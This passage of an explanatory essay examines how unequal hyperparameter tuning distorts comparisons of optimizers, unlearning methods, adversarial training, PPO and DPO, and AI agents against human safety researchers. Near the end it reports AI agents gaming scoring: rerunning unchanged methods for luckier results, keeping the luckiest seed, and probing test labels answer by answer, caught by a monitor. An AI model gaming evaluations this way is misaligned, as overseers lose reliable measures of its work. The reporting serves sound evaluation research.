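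Ties are consistent with the argument, and on some tasks the choice of optimizer made no difference, but on others it mattered a lot. Adam took 60% as many steps as momentum to train a language model to a target error. The best value of *ε* varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks, so no single default could have suited them all. NAdam, a variant of Adam, reached 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, with *ε* set to 9,475. The best published result with standard image processing was 76.5%, using momentum.

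Choi and colleagues noticed afterwards that fewer than 20 trials would often have been enough. But that count includes only trials in the final search spaces, which the team chose after earlier trials over much wider ranges and with years of experience with similar models. They say this effort is hard to measure. They also fixed the batch size for each task, and other work had found that the gaps between optimizers can grow with batch size.

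### A narrow search space inside a broad one

Widening the search space helped Adam in those experiments, but it can also hurt. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, showed this with a single optimizer, AdamW. This is Adam with weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. They defined two search spaces, one entirely inside the other:

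| Hyperparameter | Narrow space | Broad space |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0002 to 0.005 | 0.000005 to 0.02 |
| Weight decay | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.000005 to 2 |
| 1 − *β*₁ | 0.1 | 0.001 to 1 |

They ran 100 settings from each space on eight tasks. To imitate a team with 20 trials, they drew 20 of the 100 results and kept the best, and they repeated this 1,000 times. The median scores on five of the tasks were:

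| Task | Narrow space | Broad space |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification with ResNet-50 (error) | 23.3% | 24.3% |
| Image classification with a vision transformer (error) | 22.0% | 23.6% |
| Speech recognition with Conformer (word error rate) | 7.6% | 8.1% |
| Speech recognition with DeepSpeech (word error rate) | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| Translation (BLEU, higher is better) | 31.4 | 31.0 |

The narrow search space did better on all eight, though on two of them the difference was less than 0.1%. With unlimited trials, the broad space would have done at least as well, because it contains every setting in the narrow one.

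Most of the gap arises because few trials in the broad space fall inside the narrow one. The study sampled on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold range was equally likely. On that scale, the narrow range covers about 39% of the broad range for the learning rate and 25% for weight decay, so only about one broad trial in ten falls inside both. Two teams could each truthfully report that they had tuned AdamW with 20 trials, but the team searching the broad space would get only about two in the region where the other gets all 20, and even those two may have an unsuitable *β*₁.

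Sometimes a search leaves out a hyperparameter because nobody thought to vary it. Dahl and colleagues trained an image classifier with Nesterov, a version of momentum, and got a test error of 3.8%, compared with 4.1% for AdamW. After they made a small change to the last block of the network, Nesterov's error rose to 7.3% even at its best learning rate, while AdamW's was 4.2%. The change had made training unstable at the start. When the team raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps, Nesterov's error returned to 3.8%.

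The result was more extreme for a 200-layer network. After the team added extra normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, Nesterov failed at every learning rate they tried. Raising the learning rate gradually didn't help this time, but capping the size of the gradient did. With the cap, Nesterov had an error of 20.9%, against 27.2% for AdamW. A researcher who varied only the learning rate could have concluded, even after many trials, that Nesterov could not train this network.

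Dahl and colleagues conclude that the tuning procedure, including the search space, is part of the algorithm. On this view, any comparison of Adam with momentum is really a comparison of Adam tuned in one particular way with momentum tuned in another.

### Users with small budgets

*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* also counts the search space as part of the optimizer, but it treats ease of tuning as part of an optimizer's merit because most users can't run hundreds of trials. Someone with five trials on a new problem would usually be better off with an optimizer that does fairly well at almost any learning rate than with one that does best but only in a tiny range.

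In the paper, the team defines an optimizer as an update rule together with a probability distribution for each hyperparameter, and asks inventors to supply both. Inventors had not supplied the distributions, so the team made its own. It ran a wide random search on a set of tasks, kept the settings whose results were within 20% of the best, and fitted a distribution to them. It then used the same distributions on every task and recorded the expected best result at each number of trials.

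Across nine tasks, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to give the best result at every budget. Versions of SGD were about 20% worse on average with few trials and about 10% worse with many. Tuning all of Adam's hyperparameters did worse at small budgets but came within 2–3% of tuning the learning rate alone at large ones. As with AlgoPerf, the benchmark that Dahl and colleagues were building, the broader search gave worse results when trials were scarce, even though it contains the narrower one.

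The paper criticises Choi and colleagues for choosing search spaces separately for each dataset, which assumes that the user already knows roughly where the good settings are. This objection is fair for someone facing a new problem, but the paper's own distributions came largely from the tasks on which it then tested the optimizers, and it didn't count the work of finding them in the budget. It justifies this on the grounds that other people can reuse the distributions. That holds only if new tasks resemble the old ones, and the results for *ε* suggest that they sometimes don't.

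The two papers mostly answer different questions. Choi and colleagues asked whether Adam could match momentum when a careful expert tuned both. The other team asked which optimizer to pick with a few trials and little prior knowledge. A researcher who wants to know whether a safety technique can work at all should care about the first question, but an engineer who must set the technique up again for every new model has good reason to care about the second.

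### Four meanings of "equal"

Someone who promises to tune two methods equally could mean at least four things:

| What the comparison holds equal | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The number of trials | Which method does better for someone who can afford this many runs in these search spaces? |
| Compute | Which method gives the better result for the same machine time? |
| Human effort | Which method gives the better result for equally skilled people working equally long? |
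| Nothing, with each method at its best | Which method can reach the better result? |

*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared two optimizers, AdamW and Muon. AdamW rescales each parameter separately, while Muon, which dates from 2024, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the update across its directions. The team tried 23 settings of each optimizer on two small language models and two image tasks, then trained with each optimizer's best setting on five seeds. With equal amounts of training data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs.

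But Muon's calculations took longer, so it processed data at only 34–47% of AdamW's speed. When the team gave both optimizers equal training time, Muon's average loss over the run was still about 20–22% lower on images, but AdamW did 3–7% better on language. Giving both optimizers the same number of tuning trials also gave Muon more compute. On the smaller language model, 23 Muon runs would take about as much machine time as 61 AdamW runs of the same length.

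Muon also depended more on tuning. With one setting picked at random from the 23, it was on average 13.7% worse than its own best, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With the best of ten, the gap was 0.7% for Muon and 0.1% for AdamW. Akhtar and colleagues point out that trying 23 settings for each optimiser does not guarantee that the two searches covered their spaces equally well. The speeds come from basic code on a single graphics processor and don't apply to large models with optimised code.

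The equal-time result has a further problem. The team compared speed using settings it had picked because they did best for a given amount of data. Dahl and colleagues show why this matters by tuning AdamW on ImageNet for runs of 186,666 steps and again for runs of 233,333. The median errors were 22.7% and 22.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If a paper aiming for low error publishes the longer run, a rival can match its accuracy in a fifth less time just by tuning for speed, and so appear to have invented a faster optimizer.

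Equal human effort is the hardest of the four to arrange, because people learn from one project to the next and rarely record the ideas they discarded. Dahl and colleagues give the example of a researcher who tries a thousand methods on a few tasks and finds one that works "without much tuning". Trying the thousand methods was itself a form of tuning. Their benchmark partly addresses this by having inventors submit their own methods and search spaces, to be tested under common rules on varied tasks. Each method then at least has a motivated advocate, though some advocates will still have more time and skill than others.

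Nobody can observe a method's best possible performance, but some signs suggest that a search has come close. One is that further trials have stopped improving the score. Another, which Choi and colleagues checked for every optimizer, is that the best setting lies well inside the range searched. If the best learning rate is the highest one tried, a higher one might be better still. The claim that a technique cannot work is about its best possible performance, so a tie or a loss at 20 trials each is relevant only if those trials came close to it.

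### How two search spaces can support opposite conclusions

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) formalized this problem in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us*. They study the whole process, from choosing a search space to forming a belief about which algorithm is better, and ask when it can lead to two contradictory beliefs.

Their device is a demon, borrowed from Descartes, who wants to mislead a researcher. The demon can't forge results. It can only choose how to carry out the search, including the ranges, and it has a limited time *t* in which to do so. Let *p* be a claim such as "SGD generalises better than Adam". Write B*p* for "the researcher believes *p*" and ◇ₜB*p* for "within time *t*, the demon could bring the researcher to believe *p*". The process is deceptive if

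◇ₜB*p* and ◇ₜB(not *p*)

are both true. The demon could then get either belief by choosing the search, and the researcher would have genuine experimental results to support it. No real demon is necessary. Wilson's team and Choi's team acted in good faith, and their choices of what to tune were enough to produce conflicting conclusions about Adam. The same is true of the two learning rates that reversed the order of KL Min and RMU.

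Cooper and colleagues' remedy is a more cautious researcher, who believes *p* only if an ordinary researcher would believe it and the demon could not have brought that ordinary researcher to believe the opposite:

B\**p* = B*p* and not ◇ₜB(not *p*).

This researcher can't reach contradictory conclusions. To believe *p*, they must have ruled out every permitted search that would support "not *p*", and they would need such a search to believe "not *p*".

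In practice nobody can run every possible search, so the paper proves the guarantee for a version of random search. The proof assumes limits on the demon's time and on how much the permitted search distributions can differ. The researcher runs many trials and reaches a conclusion only if repeated samples of those trials agree.

The guarantee depends on which search spaces are permitted. If Wilson's team had allowed only the default *ε*, this method could have consistently ranked Adam as worse, which would still be misleading because the space was badly chosen. The cautious researcher will also often reach no conclusion. That may be acceptable in a journal, but a laboratory deciding where its staff will work next month can't always wait. It can at least record that the evidence was inconclusive, rather than that the technique failed.

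### Optimizers for language models in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 many papers claimed that a new optimizer could train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, yet most developers still used AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the claimed gain came from comparisons with poorly tuned AdamW. Many papers had trained AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0006, copied from the recipe for GPT-3. On a model with about 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast.

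Wen's team compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimizer, they started from settings close to its inventors' own, varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the validation loss, and repeated this until nothing improved. They ran this full search for six combinations of model size and amount of data. For larger runs, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale, and for the largest models they extrapolated the settings from the trend. They checked one such extrapolation for AdamW against a full search, and its loss was within 0.003 of the best found. Varying one hyperparameter at a time can miss a good combination of two, so even the settings from a full search may not be the best.

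Their results show why giving every optimizer the same settings is unfair. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion. Fixing it at 0.1 for all three, as many experimenters had, would have seemed neutral but favored AdamW. Doubling the learning rate of another optimizer, SOAP, from its best value eliminated its lead over a rival.

The team measured each optimizer's speed by calculating how much data AdamW would need to reach the same loss. No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The fastest optimizers, including Muon and SOAP, all used matrix calculations. Their advantage shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where it no longer improved scores on other language tests. The team predicted from a fitted trend that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters on a standard amount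 of data.

Another 2025 benchmark, by Semenov and colleagues, ranked two optimizers of a different kind above Muon. Wen and colleagues, who found a different winner, attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov's most heavily tuned runs used at most 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) per batch, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Semenov's team also reused smaller models' learning rates on larger models, and these rates were well below the best ones found in Wen's searches.

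The prediction that Muon's advantage would vanish now looks doubtful. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, June 2026), a sequel by an overlapping team, replaces weight decay with a method called Hyperball. In many modern networks, doubling all the weights in a matrix barely changes the output, which depends mainly on the matrix's direction. The larger the weights, the less a step of a given size changes that direction. Hyperball keeps the overall size of the weights and of each update constant, so the learning rate directly controls how far the matrix turns. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than AdamW, compared with about 10% for Muon with ordinary weight decay. The earlier decline was therefore at least partly due to using Muon with constant weight decay, which no search over the old hyperparameters would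 have revealed.

A month later, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, asked whether Hyperball was a better optimizer or a better learning-rate schedule. They ran Muon with Hyperball and recorded how far each step turned the weights. Then they ran ordinary Muon, recalculating its learning rate before every step to produce the same turn. They also did the reverse. Changing only the learning rate reproduced much of each optimizer's behaviour in the other. This comes close to an inclusion argument, because it suggests that ordinary Muon could have had most of the benefit with the right schedule.

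However, Xiao and colleagues found that schedule by running Hyperball first. A person tuning ordinary Muon would probably not find a learning rate that depends on the state of the weights at every step. Hyperball was also easier to tune. Across networks of very different depths, its best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 to 4 with weight decay. This helps a developer who can tune only a small model before training a large one, even if the two methods perform equally well with their best settings.

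Evidence from larger models also favours the matrix methods. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, some on trillions of tokens. Muon and SOAP consistently reached lower loss than AdamW, but SOAP did so only after the team fixed its standard code, which updated part of its calculation every ten steps and left out the newest gradient. On a model with 621 million parameters, this caused temporary oscillations. At 8 billion parameters, training broke down and SOAP did much worse than AdamW. To fix this, the team had to update at every step and also include the newest gradient. Anyone who had tuned only the published settings would have concluded that SOAP doesn't work at scale.

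A full search was impractical at this size, so the NVIDIA team matched learning rates by making the optimizers' typical updates equally large. It gave all of them a weight decay of 0.1, although the smaller study had found that the best value can differ widely between optimizers. Muon's lead was clearest with very large batches, of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW became unstable. Khona and colleagues suspect that AdamW's running average of squared gradients becomes unreliable there. They left *ε*, which is added to that average, at its default of 0.00000001. Some of AdamW's trouble with large batches could therefore come from leaving *ε* untuned, which also made Adam look worse than SGD in 2017. A search over *ε* at the largest batch size would test this.

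## Unequal tuning in methods that train models to be safer

The problems that optimizer researchers found also affect comparisons of methods for training safer models. Researchers often try to treat these methods alike by giving them all the same settings. Chew and colleagues looked at eight earlier benchmarks for unlearning in image models and found that five used one configuration for every method.

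### One learning rate for nine methods

The reversal of KL Min and RMU between shared learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00005 came from a larger experiment, in which Chew and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods on two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. They used a benchmark they had built, GEMMU, which covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits.

The team then searched for settings separately for each method, and the results show why a shared learning rate favors some methods over others. On LLaVA, the best rate for a method called IDK was 0.0002, 200 times the best rate for gradient ascent, 0.000001. Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, so large steps soon damage the rest of the model's knowledge. IDK trains the model to reply that it doesn't know, and this fixed target is probably why it can take much larger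 steps safely.

A shared learning rate of 0.00001 would be ten times too high for gradient ascent and twenty times too low for IDK. On Qwen, IDK barely affected the model's knowledge of fruits at that rate or at two higher ones, and worked only at 0.0002. A team that takes its shared setting from one method's published recipe tests that method at a tuned setting and the others at an arbitrary one.

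### What remained after a separate search

The team tried four learning rates for each method that has one. For some of these methods, it also tried three values of an extra setting. The table shows six of the nine methods at their best settings. Each number is the average score on the retain set minus the average on the forget set, calculated from the published test scores.

| Method | How it works | LLaVA | Qwen |
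|---|---|---|---|
| GADiff | Gradient ascent on the forget set, ordinary training on the retain set | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| SCRUB | Moves answers away from the original model's on the forget set, and towards them on the retain set | 31.1 | 59.0 |
| IDK | Trains the model to say it doesn't know | 34.4 | 31.4 |
| KL Min | Gradient ascent, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 34.0 | 0.6 |
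| RMU | Disrupts the model's internal signals on the forget set | 17.9 | 31.3 |
| MANU | Removes neurons that matter mainly for the forget set | 4.2 | 21.6 |

When each method was tuned separately, GADiff and SCRUB, two of the oldest and simplest, did best overall. GADiff was far ahead of MANU, a 2025 method, on both models, although an earlier benchmark had ranked MANU higher.

KL Min beat RMU on LLaVA, so the higher of the two shared rates had ranked the two methods correctly there. On Qwen, KL Min had almost no effect. The model answered 88.81% of multiple-choice questions about pictures in the forget set correctly, compared with 88.82% before training. The team was trying to prevent false negatives, but it had searched KL Min only up to a rate of 0.00002 on Qwen, and the best result came at that upper limit. KL Min had needed a rate of 0.00005 on LLaVA, so its poor result on Qwen may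 be a false negative.

The other searches have a similar weakness. Eight methods have a learning rate, and each was tuned on two models, for a total of sixteen searches. The best rate was the highest one tried in eleven of them and the lowest in one. GADiff and SCRUB did best at the highest rate tried on both models, so they might also have improved with a higher one. The team further handicapped RMU by fixing the layer where it acts.

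The score also rises when a model improves on the retain set. On LLaVA, IDK ranks just above KL Min, although KL Min forgot more, cutting the average on the forget set from 60.6 to 23.6 while IDK cut it only to 36.6. IDK made up the difference because the model's average on the retain set rose from 56.8 to 71.0 during training. KL Min can hardly gain points this way, because its penalty keeps the model close to its original answers.

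RMU's result depends on how the question refers to the concept. After RMU training, Qwen answered only 2.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly when a picture showed the concept it was trained to forget, but 83.9% when the question named the concept in words. RMU broke the link between the picture and the knowledge but left the knowledge in place. That might be enough to stop a model from identifying a stranger's face, but not to remove its knowledge of pathogens.

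Chew and colleagues conclude that no method solved the task. Even GADiff, in making LLaVA forget, cut its accuracy on multiple-choice picture questions in the retain set from 72% to 48%. The conclusion is fairly safe for the settings tried, but because so many searches ended at a limit, it is weaker evidence about the best these methods can do.

### Similar results with text

Older methods have also gained from proper tuning in text-only models. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) proposes a new unlearning method and compares it with eight others on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. The team tuned each method with Bayesian optimisation, starting from its recommended settings, and scored it by the percentage drop in performance on the forget set minus the percentage drop on the retain set. RMU, from 2024, scored 85.9, ahead of several newer methods,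 including SimNPO at 62.8 and SatImp at 75.6. The team says that this contradicts earlier literature, and that baselines often look weaker than they are when tuning budgets are small.

The new method still won with a score of 91.7, but its lead over RMU was much smaller than its lead over SimNPO. Each final score comes from a single run, so part of the six-point lead over RMU could be due to chance.

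The final score relies on another language model as a judge, so Yüce and colleagues also had to guide the search with a substitute that takes less compute. On a smaller model, a method called FUNDIAL almost matched the new method on the substitute (0.712 against 0.717) but got less than half its final score (35.4 against 78.1). Equally thorough searches can therefore leave one method better tuned than another if the substitute suits it better.

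### Held-out photographs and tests that teach

Many unlearning papers train a model to forget a set of examples and then test it on the same examples. None of the eight benchmarks that Chew and colleagues reviewed kept training and test examples fully apart, and five did not separate them at all. GEMMU uses five photographs of each concept for training and ten others for testing. In a typical run, the model did worse on training photographs than on new ones for concepts it was meant to forget, and better for concepts it was meant to retain. Testing on the training photographs would therefore have exaggerated both the forgetting and the retention. The gap was much larger for photographs than for text questions, probably because photographs of Tokyo Tower vary more than sentences that contain its name.

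The team still chose each method's settings by its scores on the training photographs, because five photographs per concept were too few to set some aside for validation. This keeps the test data out of tuning, but it may favor settings that make the model memorize the training photographs.

Testing on invented facts can also produce false positives. Researchers often teach a model about fictitious people and then train it to forget them, so that they control exactly what it knew. In GEMMU, models lost such facts quickly, mostly in the first pass through the data, while knowledge from their original training faded much more slowly. A method that does well on TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious people, may therefore remove much less of a model's real knowledge of chemistry.

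Researchers also disagree about how to tell whether knowledge is gone. In a common test, they fine-tune the unlearned model briefly on harmless material and check whether the knowledge returns. One team applied this test to a model trained with RMU to forget hazardous biology. After training on five examples from the retain set, the model's accuracy on the biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it had scored before unlearning. Results like this persuaded many researchers that unlearning only hides knowledge.

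In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests can add knowledge to a model as well as reveal what it already has. Phi-1.5 predates TOFU, so it could not have learned about that benchmark's invented authors. After the researchers fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors, it did better on questions about the others. It could not have been recovering forgotten facts, so the questions must have contained patterns that gave away some of the answers.

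Their second objection is that when an attack adds an optimised string of text to the prompt, the string could in principle contain the test answers. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits. Feng and colleagues estimate that storing enough answers to reach the attack's 55% accuracy on a four-option test of 1,300 questions takes about 1,430 bits. The string therefore has room for those answers, but an attacker who optimises it on fewer than ten questions has little opportunity to put them there.

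The evidence on answer formats is stronger. With one such string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3% when it had to write out its answer. In another test, Feng and colleagues searched for short additions to the prompt that would produce the right answer. Both RMU and another method, NPO, made this slightly harder than with the original model when answers were judged by letters. When the model had to write out its answers, RMU made it harder on biology, while NPO tended to make it easier. Even with perfect tuning, we couldn't tell which method is better without knowing how people will use the model.

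These objections weaken the case against unlearning more than they show that it works. The relearning result still suggests that RMU left much of the knowledge in place, because five examples can hardly teach a model biology, though they might teach it to answer by letter. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers limit and report how much information an attack can add, and test several answer formats.

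### Early stopping in adversarial training

An older case concerns image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier mistake a dog for a truck by changing the photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training defends against this by finding, at each training step, the small change to each image that most increases the loss, then training the model on the changed image. After Madry and colleagues popularised the method in 2017, other teams proposed many refinements. One of the best known, TRADES (2019), balances accuracy on ordinary images against stability under attack.

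Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, reran plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and measured the error on attacked test images throughout. The error fell to about 43% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to about 51% by the end of training. Anyone who used the final model as a baseline was therefore using a much worse model than the same run had produced earlier. When Rice's team instead kept the model with the lowest error, plain adversarial training matched TRADES, and early stopping could match the gains of almost all the recent refinements.

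The number of training steps is a hyperparameter, but few people had treated it as one here. The released TRADES code stopped one pass through the data after its learning-rate cut, close to the best stopping point, so TRADES benefited from early stopping and the baseline did not. Using test images to find the point of lowest error would have given the baseline an unfair advantage. Rice's team therefore also chose the stopping point using 1,000 images held out from the training set, and the result was nearly as good as with test images.

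The verdict still holds for the methods of that time. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard with stronger attacks, the early-stopped model and TRADES both classify about 53% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Later systems score much higher. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) reports 74%, achieved with artificially generated training images and far more computing power. Several of the strongest later systems use the TRADES loss, so it would have been a mistake to discard TRADES because its original lead had disappeared.

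### PPO and DPO

Developers often have people choose between two responses, then train a language model to make the preferred kind more likely. In the older method, a reward model learns to predict people's choices. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher.

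DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither a reward model nor new responses. For a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻, it minimises

−log σ(*β* log[π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)] − *β* log[π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻)]),

where π is the probability that the model now assigns to a response, π₀ is the probability that the original model assigned to it, *β* is a hyperparameter, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favor the preferred response over the rejected one more than the original model did.

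Rafailov's team reported that DPO did as well as PPO or better, and many developers switched to it because it was much simpler to run. PPO has many more settings that matter, so limited tuning hurts its results more than DPO's.

Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, looked for the settings that were limiting PPO's performance. The changes that helped most were using much larger batches, rescaling the training signal within each batch, and letting the reference model, which keeps PPO from drifting too far, slowly follow the model in training. With these changes, PPO beat DPO on every task, from dialogue to programming. PPO solved 22.4% of a set of programming-contest problems, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, an earlier specialized system. Xu's team also gave a reason for DPO's weaker results that is unrelated to tuning. DPO learns only from a fixed set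 of responses, so it can end up favoring responses that are unlike any in that set and that nobody has judged.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024), a later comparison, found a smaller gap. PPO was ahead by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks, while better preference data improved some scores by up to 8%. The claim that DPO generally matches PPO has therefore not held up, but the difference is small enough that DPO can be the sensible choice for a team with little computing power. DPO is still in regular use. In a 2026 experiment, AI agents had about half an hour on one graphics processor to train each model, and 95% of their methods against power-seeking used preference optimisation, mostly DPO.

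### One attempt against 150

That experiment comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. The study tested whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. It also compared the agents' methods with ideas from human researchers, but the two sides had very different chances to tune.

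For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model with it, received a score and tried again. The agents shared their results and code. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use benchmark data, and another copy of Claude checked their code for violations.

The score came from three to five public benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores 40%, while one that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero. Any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following also failed. The best methods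 closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success).

On the human side, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to write down a training objective, the data and how to produce it. The study team then implemented each idea and trained the model with three random seeds. The researchers saw no results and could not revise anything. Using three seeds doesn't test whether another learning rate would have worked. The best human idea on deception suggested a learning rate and other settings as "starting values to tune", but its author never got to tune them.

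The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On deception, it closed 82% of the gap, compared with about 68% for the best of six human ideas. In its public summary, Anthropic compared an average of 85% for the agents' best methods over several runs with an average of 20% for the human ideas. Most of that difference comes from comparing the agents' best methods with the average human idea. Chen and colleagues say that the agents' figure is too high because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods (the best-of-*n* effect), and that they do not regard this as a direct comparison.

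On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A good idea could easily fail this way if the learning rate was too high. The agents' methods often failed the check too, but the agents could read the result and try something gentler. The best human write-up on deception included a plan to respond to such a failure by moving the model partway back towards its original state and checking again.

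The two sides' ideas were also similar, according to the write-ups for deception. The best human idea and the best agent method both train the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question, using its own honest answers as the target. The agents' version adds pairs of examples that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, so that the model learns to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything. The 14-point gap between them is better evidence that refinement helps than that one side started with a better idea.

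### Giving the human ideas more attempts

Chen and colleagues ran another experiment that comes closer to a fair test. They compared 30 new agent runs, each starting from one of the human ideas, with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully first and then improve it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. Both groups reached similar scores.

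Starting from human ideas didn't improve the agents' final results, but the agents may not have stayed with those ideas for long. In a related test on disguised harmful requests, the team gave five agents five different human ideas. Within about 20 methods, these agents were exploring no more widely than agents that had all started from a single human idea, and they later settled mostly on one family of methods. To learn how good each human idea was, the team would have had to keep the agents on that idea for the whole run.

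The agents also cost less. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, at about $4 an hour each in fees for running Claude, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. Neither figure includes the cost of graphics processors. The savings are a reasonable argument for a laboratory to use agents, though they are little evidence of whose ideas are better.

### Whether the agents' methods really work

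The evidence that the agents' methods reduce the failures is stronger than the evidence that they beat human ideas. For each failure, the team kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. The team then selected, from the leading methods for each failure, the one with the best hidden score for further tests. The paper acknowledges that this made the hidden benchmark a validation set for that choice.

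The main independent test was therefore Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the trained model to try to provoke bad behavior. A judge then scores the worst behavior from 1 to 10. Models trained with the selected methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

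For two failures, the team also audited methods from lower down the leaderboard. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, with lower scores being safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced this to 5.4, and the winning method reduced it to 5.7. On prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5 and the winning method 2.1. The middle methods achieved nearly all of the improvement, so a 14-point lead on the benchmarks might make no difference in an audit. The team offers several explanations but says that four methods per failure are too few to decide between them.

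The trained models also got worse at following instructions. Their scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The capability check used only 200 test questions, so it could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. The paper describes the check as a way to rule out a collapse, not as proof that nothing changed.

Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and 26 of these were such reruns. One rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported result.

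Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only failures that existing tests can measure, that they did not check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning, and that researchers at leading laboratories might have produced stronger ideas with more time and resources.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Here too the targets differed, because the agent optimised the audit score directly, while Anthropic's own training had to prepare the model for far more than these ten failures.

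### Two researchers with a week to iterate

An earlier Anthropic study did let people revise their work. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the task was to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure was the performance gap recovered:

(strong model's score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score).

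The best possible score is what the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. A result of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Their best result was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

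The lack of a second attempt can't explain the human result this time. But the two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and had many more hours. The comparison is good evidence that agents can find better methods for this task than those four, but we can't infer from it what two people with the same freedom and 800 hours would have found. People also contributed to the agents' result by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague direction. Without those directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered much less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the human baseline.

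The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set in effect became a validation set. Some tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Others worked out the correct label by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, says the team detected and disqualified such entries.

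Testing the methods on other tasks is a better check. The team tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming, retuning the hyperparameters but changing nothing else. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, about double the human baseline for programming. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made programming performance worse. Luck on one dataset therefore doesn't explain the best method's success, although its advantage varies a good deal between tasks.

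Wen and colleagues also noticed that an automated search that judges ideas only by their scores may drop a whole direction after one bad run. An agent that reads the training logs can see that the updates grew out of control, correct the settings and run the method again. The authors present this as an impression from many development runs, not as a tested result.

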